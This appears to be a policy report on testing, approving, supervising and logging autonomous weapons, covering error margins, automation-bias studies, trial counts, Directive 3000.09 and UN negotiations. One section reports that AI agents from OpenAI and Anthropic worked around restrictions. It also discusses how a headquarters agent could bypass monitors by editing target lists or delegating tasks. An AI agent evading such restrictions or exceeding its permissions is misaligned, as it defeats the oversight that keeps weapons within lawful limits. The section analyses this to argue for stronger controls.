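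A proof also takes the rule as given, so it would be just as valid for a boundary drawn around the wrong village. Many monitors check only whether the vehicle itself is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrates on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead checks whether a high-level command would leave a vehicle able to finish its journey, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A weapon needs checks at both levels, because a drone can fly safely to a place where nobody should have sent it.

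### How much margin a position error needs

Meeting the assumption about sensors can require a weapon to turn back well before it reaches the boundary. Suppose jamming forces a weapon to fly 10 km without satellite navigation, estimating its position from its speed and heading. Suppose also that the standard deviation (typical spread) of its position error towards the boundary is 1% of the distance flown, or 100 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the true position will be more than 3.09 standard deviations too far in that direction on only one flight in 1,000. To keep the chance of crossing at one in 1,000, the weapon must turn back when its *estimated* position is still about 309 metres from the boundary.

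The required margin grows with the distance flown and with the confidence that commanders want:

| Accepted chance of crossing | After 5 km | After 10 km | After 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 116 m | 233 m | 465 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 155 m | 309 m | 618 m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 238 m | 475 m | 951 m |

In a permitted area 2 km square, a margin of 309 metres on every side leaves a usable square about 1.4 km across, less than half the permitted area. The stopping distance and the reach of the blast reduce it further. The margin may frustrate a commander, but without it the weapon would depend on an imprecise estimate of its position to stay within the limits.

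In the bottom row, about half as much margin again makes a crossing 1,000 times less likely, but only if the bell curve is accurate for extremely rare errors. Real navigation errors can be larger than it predicts, for example when a sensor fails or somebody enters the wrong starting point. The result is also sensitive to the 1% figure. If the true standard deviation is 2%, a weapon with a margin of 309 metres will cross about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. If an army launches 50 such weapons with independent errors, and each has the intended 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing, there is a 5% chance that at least one will cross.

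### Whether an operator can step in

Many proposals add a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. How much protection this gives depends first on how much time that person has. Suppose a drone sends each target to an operator and waits ten seconds for a veto before firing. If the radio signal takes a second each way, the operator has eight seconds to decide. If five drones send targets at once, the operator has less than two seconds for each. Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A steering wheel is useful to an attentive person in a slow car, but it gives a distracted person in fast, dense traffic "merely the illusion of control".

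The radio link may not support close supervision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists low bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in war. It argues that armies should command advanced machines by setting the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, rather than control them in detail. Many Western armies say they treat junior officers this way. This approach copes with jamming better than constant supervision does, but a junior officer can recognise when an order no longer serves its purpose, and a machine may not. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts. Until that changes, a weapon that operates without a link needs tighter limits on area, time and number of attacks.

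The operator's display matters as much as the link. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) warns of data overload and of screens that hide a system's complexity without reducing it. An operator has to notice what is happening, understand what it means for the mission and foresee what will happen next. A video feed with a box around a vehicle may help only with the first of these tasks.

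People are also bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Puscas reports that operators cannot keep up constant attention in a passive role, and that the more reliable the automation is, the less ready they are to take over when it fails. To keep operators attentive, designers can ask them to search the scene for particular objects or prompt them to check the system's status, but one expert Puscas interviewed thought the real solution was to give them meaningful work. Because reliability weakens supervision, legislators should be wary when they are reassured that a very reliable weapon also has a human supervisor.

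### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Army investigators found it in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019), but experiments with military personnel are rare. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

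On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Both percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate the bias. The paper's statistical model estimates that the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

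Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though they caution that this measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Even so, an operator may reject a weapon's correct warning about a civilian vehicle.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained people may adjust their trust if they receive honest test results, but the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI than the public and had done better in the practice rounds.

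Other studies also suggest that experience matters. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 people, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found bias had used paid online participants with little reason to check the advice.

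So the bias is probably smaller in trained operators than the most alarming studies imply. But the West Point experiment measured only mistakes made by following bad advice. Someone who supervises an autonomous weapon is more likely to make the opposite mistake, failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey, whereas a supervisor may be six hours into a night shift. Before relying on a human veto, a reviewer should ask for trials in which the weapon makes occasional, unannounced mistakes during a long, mostly uneventful watch, and should ask what share of those mistakes operators stopped in time.

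### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how much harm a failure would cause as well as how likely it is. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before someone corrects it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range and the time until a person can intervene. He compares four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four have the same faulty targeting software.

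| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong strikes possible before a person decides again |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a munition that searches for radars | Over 2.5 hours | One, somewhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks before each attack | Hours | One per approval |
| Drone that attacks without asking | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

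Like a HARM, a Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but it has more than 30 times as long to find one. Operators can stop launching Harpies after a mistake, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

The argument gives a rough ceiling on the number of wrong attacks a particular weapon can make, which is either its ammunition or the number of attacks it can make before somebody stops it, whichever is smaller. A drone with eight missiles that attacks every five minutes could make about four wrong attacks if its operators need 20 minutes to notice and stop it. If they lose the link, it could make eight. A rule requiring the drone to get permission after every two attacks would reduce the ceiling to two, even if an enemy had completely fooled the detector, because the rule only depends on counting attacks.

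Scharre's comparison favours keeping a person in the decision, but he assumes that this person has enough information to make a real choice. If the operator approves everything, the drone that needs permission can do as much damage as the one that doesn't. A low limit on attacks without permission can also be dangerous. It would be a poor rule for the Phalanx, because a ship under attack by ten missiles cannot wait for permission after shooting down two. It is a much better rule for a drone that hunts vehicles on land, where each attack is more likely to be a mistake and a short delay is less likely to be fatal to its own side.

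### When the software can look for a way around

The Pentagon is adding AI agents to battle management, the work of following a battle and assigning forces and weapons to tasks. An AI agent is typically a language model that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry out an instruction. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had worked around restrictions. These incidents did not involve weapons, but they are relevant to runtime monitors, which rely partly on the assumption that the primary controller can act only through the switch.

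A fixed-function munition easily meets this assumption. Its software turns sensor readings into steering commands and a decision to strike, and it cannot edit its own map or write to another computer. It can misidentify a bus, but if a monitor blocks the attack, it cannot search for another route to the same goal. An agent with access to a command network might find one, for example by changing a target list, giving the task to a different system or treating a vague order as permission. The October reports therefore give much more reason to worry about agents in headquarters than about a Phalanx or a Harpy.

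An agent may eventually supply the boundaries and targets that a simple munition then follows exactly. If the agent supplied the wrong limits, the munition's monitor would enforce them while working as designed. Written instructions to the agent would be weak protection. It would be safer to keep the limits in a separate system that the agent can read but not change, and to require a person to approve any change. A reviewer can test this by asking for a list of everything the agent has permission to change and checking whether it includes the target profile, the map, the clock or the monitor.

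## Testing and approving a weapon before use

Developers usually test an autonomous weapon in stages. They state the conditions in which commanders may use it, test its parts, simulate whole missions, and then take it to a range where people try to defeat it. Lawyers review the evidence, senior officials approve or reject the weapon, and developers test it again after later changes. If developers state the conditions vaguely, every later stage is weaker because nobody can tell whether the tests matched the intended use.

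### Conditions, failures and parts

For the drone sent to attack armour in a valley, a testable statement might cover armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, from no higher than 300 metres, in rain but not snow, with satellite navigation jammed for up to 10 km and no more than five civilian vehicles nearby. Testers can vary each of these conditions, and a commander can check most of them before launch. A supplier could claim to have met a vaguer statement, such as "all-weather land operations", after testing the drone for a week on a dry range.

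Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense's current public directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines failure as any inability to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, jamming, a decoy, an operator's mistake or a situation nobody foresaw. Under this definition, a supplier must count a wrong attack as a failure even if the enemy tricked the weapon into it. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no figure for those levels.

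A failure rate also needs a unit, because "one in 1,000" could mean one failure per 1,000 attacks, missions or civilian vehicles seen. A drone that passes 500 civilian vehicles on a mission has a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one if the rate is per vehicle, but only a 0.1% chance if it is per mission.

Engineers test the parts first. They try the detector on images it wasn't trained on, feed the navigation system false signals, and send stop orders over a weak radio link. A weapon can still fail when every part has passed. Suppose the limit on the whole weapon's typical aiming error is 40 metres, and the detector and the navigation system each contribute an independent error of 30 metres. Each error is within the limit, but the combined error is about 42 metres.

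### How many trials it takes

Once the parts work together, testers can estimate how often the whole weapon fails. Suppose a legislature wants 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 will fail. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. For the same confidence, they need about 4,740 trials if there is one failure, 6,290 if there are two, and 7,750 if there are three.

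If a weapon completes every trial without a failure, a reviewer can quickly estimate the upper limit on its failure rate, at roughly 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of trials. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 trials without a failure.

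Testers should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures beforehand. Allowing a few failures makes the test longer, but it is much less likely to reject a good weapon:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 2,995 trials with no failures | Chance of passing 7,750 trials with at most three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99% |

A weapon that fails once in 2,000 attacks is twice as good as the requirement, but it would usually not pass either test, so its supplier will be tempted to repeat the test. Repeating it also makes a substandard weapon more likely to pass. A weapon that only just misses the standard has a 5% chance of passing each time, which rises to 23% if the supplier runs the test five times and reports the best result. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every run, including any that the supplier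 stopped early.

A weapon that passes its tests fairly can still make many mistakes in use. If it fails once in every 1,000 attacks, 10,000 attacks would produce about ten failures. In this failure rate, a missile that lands in an empty field also counts the same as one that hits a bus, so a reviewer may want a separate, stricter limit for attacks on civilians.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team reports 3,000 encounters without a failure, 30 on each of 100 flights. If the light and terrain on each flight largely determined how all 30 turned out, the team has closer to 100 independent trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Consecutive frames of one video are even less independent.

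Completing 3,000 test encounters without a failure gives 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 0.1%, but only if the trials resemble the war. If 150 of those encounters took place in snow, the results for snow alone are consistent with a failure rate of 2%, which is 20 times the limit. An army fighting through the winter would be relying on those 150. The problem is worse when the weapon is used in conditions that were never tested, since no number of trials in a valley can establish the failure rate in a town. The 95% accounts only for the chance of drawing a lucky sample from the tested conditions, not for the chance that the testers chose the wrong conditions.

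### What simulation can add

Running thousands of field trials takes a long time. At 20 independent encounters a day, 2,995 would take 150 days and 7,750 more than a year. Testers can save aircraft by ending each trial when the weapon decides to attack, but they still need crews, vehicles and suitable weather. A simulator can run many more missions in the same time. It can also include scenes that nobody could safely stage with a live weapon, such as soldiers surrendering beside a tank.

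Simulation is most useful for finding failures. Engineers can look for the combination of sunlight, speed and distance at which the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, then reproduce those conditions on the range. Simulation provides much weaker evidence that failures are rare, because even a million runs without a mistake test only a simulated weapon in a simulated world. In Woo and Lee's tests of patterns meant to hide cars, for example, the simulation and the outdoor trials gave different results for where a pattern worked best, so an army that relied on the simulation would have misjudged the threat.

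To check a simulator, testers can have it predict the results of field trials before they run them. Counting failures won't help much, because in 300 trials a weapon that fails once in 10,000 and one that fails once in 2,000 will both probably have none. Testers can learn more by comparing the simulator's predictions with measurements from each trial, such as the detector's confidence score, its error in position and the distance at which it first found the target. If a drone finds tanks at 400 metres in simulation but only at 250 on the range, there is little reason to trust its simulated failure rate. A close match is reassuring, but only for the conditions compared.

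### Testing against people who adapt

Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its methods after seeing what worked before. If a test range uses the same six inflatable tanks every week, the tests will soon measure only how well the developers have learned to recognise those six. The opposing team should therefore be able to study the weapon's earlier results, choose its own decoys and camouflage, and change them between runs.

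These trials cannot show how often the weapon would fail in a war. The opposing team deliberately picks hard cases and builds on its successes, so its attempts are neither random nor independent. If the team finds a covering that makes the drone attack civilian lorries in 18 runs out of 20, it has discovered a serious weakness, but nobody can infer from that result how often a real enemy would use the covering. A reviewer needs the failure rate in ordinary conditions and a separate list of the ways the team beat the weapon, with how long each took to find and whether the developers have fixed it.

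### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or be impossible to direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that passes may still be lawful only in some conditions, and reviewers can limit their approval to those. For example, they might approve a radar-hunting drone for use over open sea but not near airports.

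Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier. Part of that choice is built into an autonomous weapon's software, so reviewers also need to examine the target profile, the threshold and any preset limit on civilian harm. A review of a drone with a threshold of 0.95 does not cover the same drone at 0.70. Lawyers therefore depend on the error rates that engineers measure. If testers never measured how often the weapon attacks tractors, the lawyers have little basis for deciding whether it can distinguish tractors from tanks.

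States also conduct the review themselves. Article 36 does not provide for an outside inspector or require governments to publish their findings. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews of any weapon that needs senior approval. A preliminary review must take place before formal development, and a completed one before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use).

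### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The US directive requires senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
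|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its displays and its training confirm this |
| Limits | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks for instructions | Operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon in such conditions |
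| Correction | Planned safeguards reduce the likelihood and effects of failure | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Later changes | No separate requirement | A system is in place to watch for changes in surroundings, data and use |

The valley drone would need both approvals. Its maker could not avoid them by arguing that the operator had "selected" a model of tank, because the directive accepts a particular formation of tanks as a selected target group, but not a model. The Phalanx does not need them, because the directive exempts from senior review supervised weapons that stop missiles and other objects from hitting bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review, and it does not apply to mines.

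Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to go through realistic testing. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the testing requirement, which is in a separate section. A commander who receives a weapon under such a waiver should still be able to ask for the test results.

The public cannot easily tell how well the process works. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), as of 2019 nobody outside the department knew of a weapon that had gone through the review required by the 2012 version. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to discuss any particular weapon's review. Legislators have better access. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that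 the law requires the department to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the revision, set a deadline of 3 September and requires a further review every year. The department does not appear to have published a revised version by early December, although it could have issued one without releasing it. The department must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so legislators need not wait for publication.

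The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and ensure it is reliable and controllable. It orders standard methods for testing national security AI, due for internal review by 3 October. The public may never see the methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

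CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. Software that only recommends targets to a person can now avoid the senior review, even if the person approves nearly all of them. The proposal would close that gap, but it would also bring many headquarters programs into a process designed for drones and missiles.

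The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill, completed by a Senate committee on 10 June, that would write the existing review into law. The Pentagon could then no longer weaken the review just by reissuing the directive. The draft would also set testing criteria and create a central collection of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than wrong attacks, so they can reveal a fault earlier.

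### Updates and learning after approval

Test results apply only to the version that testers used. One of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tried got worse on images taken from the ground after extra training on drone footage. A software update that helps a weapon recognise a new type of tank could similarly make it worse at recognising ambulances.

Repeating all 2,995 trials for each of five updates a year would take almost 15,000 trials. Engineers can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded missions and examining every case where their outputs differ. If 100,000 recorded encounters produce 40 differences, people can examine all 40. This finds many new faults, but it misses mistakes that both versions make and faults involving objects that never appeared in the recordings. Developers may also gradually tune the software to the recordings, so testers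 need some recordings that the developers have never seen.

After an update, testers have to gather the evidence about recognition again. But the proof for a separate runtime monitor still holds if the update changes neither the monitor nor the weapon's handling.

The directive requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. It does not define that term, so ten small updates could add up to a different weapon without any one triggering a review. A reviewer should compare each new version with the approved version as well as the one just before it.

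Other rules cover parts of the problem. The June memorandum tells agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should stop a supplier from quietly replacing a weapon's model. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that general software rules, in force since 8 September, require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

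An approval can become outdated even if nobody changes the software, for instance when the enemy changes its camouflage. The directive requires monitoring for this reason, but the Pentagon appears to do it unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The ten included analysis tools as well as weapons, so the finding raises concern about the department's habits in general but does not show how well it monitors autonomous weapons.

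Weapons that keep learning in the field are harder to approve. If 50 drones leave base with the same detector and each adjusts it to what it sees, the army soon has 50 detectors that nobody has tested. It would be safer for the drones to collect data during missions and for engineers to retrain one model at base, test it and install it on all of them. The army would adapt more slowly, and people could die as a result if the enemy changes its tactics every week. But if engineers retrain the model quickly and run a fixed set of tests each time, the army would keep most of the benefit of learning, and commanders would know which version they were sending out.

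### Three ideas of a sufficient standard

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued for "meaningful human certification" in place of "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use. She doubts that a person who steps in at the last second will do much good. She thinks human judgement matters more beforehand, when people approve the targets and when they certify, through rigorous testing, that the weapon performs better than people would.

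Her standard has the advantage of being measurable, but measuring it takes many trials. Suppose people make a wrong attack in one case out of 100 and a weapon in one out of 200. Testers would need roughly 3,700 trials with people and as many with the weapon to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 95% confidence. They would need even more trials if people made fewer mistakes than that. A certificate based on easy scenes would also be little evidence that the weapon performs well in hard ones.

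Nathan Wood, who defended the drone in the command centre, argues that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where, as well as on the machine itself. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it detects. If a commander sends it over a valley where she expects one civilian car, the chance of a wrong attack is 1%. If another commander sends the same drone over a road with 100 civilian cars, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 63%. A certificate for the drone would not show that the second commander had used it recklessly.

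Wood is right about this, but his view could let a supplier blame every failure on the user. The two approaches can be combined if the certificate states the conditions of use, the training and the failure rate that testers measured with ordinary operators. The supplier then remains responsible for failures within those conditions, and a user who goes outside them takes on that responsibility. The directive already contains part of this arrangement, because it requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing, certification and approval.

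The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN expert group in Geneva, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should test weapons, including through realistic simulations, carry out legal reviews similar to those required by Article 36, and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. The draft sets no acceptable failure rate, requires no outside inspection, and only encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily.

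The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. This may leave a gap, because a drone could keep "armoured vehicles" as its permitted target while its detector gradually learned to classify tractors as armoured vehicles. Whether that counts as a change of parameters depends on how states read the clause.

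The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted a later text on 5 September and that it was not yet public. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays an account in *The Washington Post*, reports that the American and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed, including requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Neither adverb appears in the December draft, so negotiators seem to have added both during 2026 and then dropped them. Their removal matters less if the later text keeps the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, since that ban already requires considerable predictability. Removing human verification is more serious for weapons that search for targets where civilians live.

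On 21 November the treaty's members, meeting in Geneva, decided to begin developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Until the group finishes, weapons reviewers have no new test to apply, and national procedures and the existing laws of war still determine what a state may field.

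### Whether the Pentagon can do the testing

A strict standard is of little use without people and test ranges to apply it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the American military's adoption of AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities. He found that drones still need a lot of pilot involvement, and that the obstacles include immature software, slow bureaucracy, a weak industrial base and dependence on Chinese components.

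Steckler wants the military to take more risks in production and experimentation, but he would modernise testing and oversight, not eliminate them. He warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using the weapons. He recommends funding test environments and teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses, and setting clear minimum requirements for what a new system must do. He expects that a major war would speed up reviews and bring in money, but that some technical problems would remain. Drones would then go to the front with any faults that nobody had found in peacetime.

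The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office that oversees operational testing by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate draft would give that office the job of confirming that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the ten authorised posts for promoting responsible AI were filled by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. Directive 3000.09 relies on that plan for its definition of robust AI and for several of its approval checks.

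The new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent lists deadlines for guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. A legislator approving the command's budget could ask how many independent trials each weapon will have completed by that date, in which conditions, and who will have the authority to order a delay if there are too few.

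## Recording and explaining what a weapon did

Even a weapon that passes strict tests will sometimes attack the wrong thing. Investigators then have to find out what happened and why, and the two questions need different evidence. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, software versions and human orders led to an outcome. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. An investigator with a complete log might learn that a drone photographed a tractor at 15:12, that its detector scored the image 0.91 for "armoured vehicle", and that the threshold was 0.85. The log would not show why the score was so high. The detector computed the score through millions of multiplications, and an engineer could read them all without learning whether the detector had responded to the tractor's outline, its hot engine or the mud around it.

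### What a usable record holds

Airliners carry flight recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash, and *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends something similar for automated systems. A weapon's record would need at least these items:

- the order, including who authorised the mission, when and for what purpose
- the limits, such as the boundary, hours, target types and threshold, with every change and who made it
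- the sensor data themselves, as well as the labels that the detector attached to them
- all detections and their scores, including those below the threshold
- the versions of the software, model and map, and the source of the training data
- what the operator's screen displayed, what the operator did, and any order that failed to arrive
- the time of each entry, from clocks that agree

Detections below the threshold are worth keeping because they include near misses, such as an ambulance that scored 0.84 as an armoured vehicle. Clock errors can also make events appear out of order. If the drone's clock runs two seconds ahead of the operator's, a stop order sent one second after the drone fired will appear to have been sent one second before it fired.

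Software changes often, so investigators need version records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that when someone alleges harm, investigators should be able to establish what the system was at the time and what had changed. If an AI agent at headquarters chose the drone's targets or boundaries, they will need the agent's records too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the tools such an agent used, the plans it rejected and the information that influenced it.

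*SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defence, proposes measuring the share of required records available after an incident. A reviewer could use the same measure for weapons, but it gives every record equal weight. A weapon that kept six of the seven items above would score 86%, even if the missing item was the sensor data.

The TRACE framework is a detailed recent attempt to build such records into robots' decision-making software. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, tested it in a simulated warehouse. For each decision, TRACE records the objects detected and the sensor readings behind them, what the robot inferred, the action it chose, the alternatives it rejected, and whether the action went as intended. In one case the robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away and the estimated risk of collision was 0.70. TRACE also recorded that the robot would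 have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

Across 500 simulated decisions, TRACE linked an average of 98.6% of the factors in a decision to sensor evidence, and Temel rates 98.1% of the decisions as reconstructable. These figures depend heavily on failure rates that Temel chose, such as a 2% chance that the software would cut off the reason for a decision. A decision also counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, some alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is false. Temel separately reports 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make the figure 95.4%. The scores for rival methods are Temel's estimates, made without running those methods. There is better evidence that TRACE needs little computing power and storage. It added 0.12 milliseconds to each decision and produced 70 to 175 megabytes of data an hour, so neither is a good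 reason to keep no record of decisions, though raw images would take much more space.

Rules for vehicle software already require traceability of this kind, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds no equivalent for drones. The Pentagon's new software rules, set out in DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), come close. They require software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", and they also require human review of safety-critical code written by AI. Read literally, the recording requirement covers an AI assistant that helped write a drone's code but not the detector that picks the drone's targets. Another paragraph requires the military to monitor the performance of each AI capability in operation, which is hard to do without knowing the version, but it does not list what a weapon must log.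 Legislators could require the same record for every model that runs inside a weapon.

### Lost and locked records

A loitering munition usually destroys its memory when it hits something. The unit that launched it can keep copies of the order, the limits and the software versions, but the images, scores and positions from the flight are lost unless the munition sends them before impact. Over a slow radio link of 10 kilobits a second, a five-kilobyte record of the last decision would take four seconds to send, and a compressed image of 50 kilobytes would take 40. Designers could have the munition send its score and position first, then the image if there is time.

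Without a radio link, a munition cannot send even the short record before it explodes. Jamming can block the transmission, and transmitting may reveal the munition's position. A hardened memory chip might survive the explosion, but somebody would have to find it, perhaps behind enemy lines. Armies have the most reason to use autonomous weapons where radio links fail, so the attacks that nobody watched are also the least likely to leave a full record. A reviewer should ask which records survive a normal attack rather than a test flight that ends with a landing.

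Armies may also encrypt surviving logs, or have a drone erase them if it comes down where an enemy could recover it, because an enemy who could read them might learn the target profile, the threshold and the launch site. Encryption also prevents courts, journalists and United Nations investigators from reading the logs without help from the army whose conduct they are examining.

Engineers can make changes to a log detectable by storing with each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the code stored with the next one. An army could give the final code to an outside body straight after a mission without revealing anything in the log. If the army later released the log, outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed it since then, but not that the entries were accurate in the first place. They would also have no way to force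 the army to release it.

### Five kinds of explanation

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which was finishing its first phase in 2018, aimed to make models easier to explain while keeping them accurate, and to help people judge when to trust them. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) described what might be possible if the programme succeeded. Testers could see which cues a weapon relied on, a weapon might be allowed to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria, and responsibility for a mistake could be traced to whoever decided to delegate the task. A retrospective on the programme appeared in 2021, and more recent research gives a better idea of which of these hopes are realistic.

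Suppose the detector gives a tractor with a raised loader arm a high score for "armoured vehicle". Each of the main kinds of explanation would give an engineer something different:

| Kind | What it might look like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | A coloured patch over the loader arm | Gives the place but not what the model made of it |
| Influential features | Hot engine +0.3, wheels −0.1 | Depends on how the method imitates a missing feature |
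| Similar training examples | Three photographs of tanks | People may not see why the model treats them as similar |
| Rule trace | Score above 0.85, inside the boundary, before 18:40 | Begins only after the detector has given its score |
| Written reason | "Tracked vehicle with a gun barrel" | Can be fluent and wrong |

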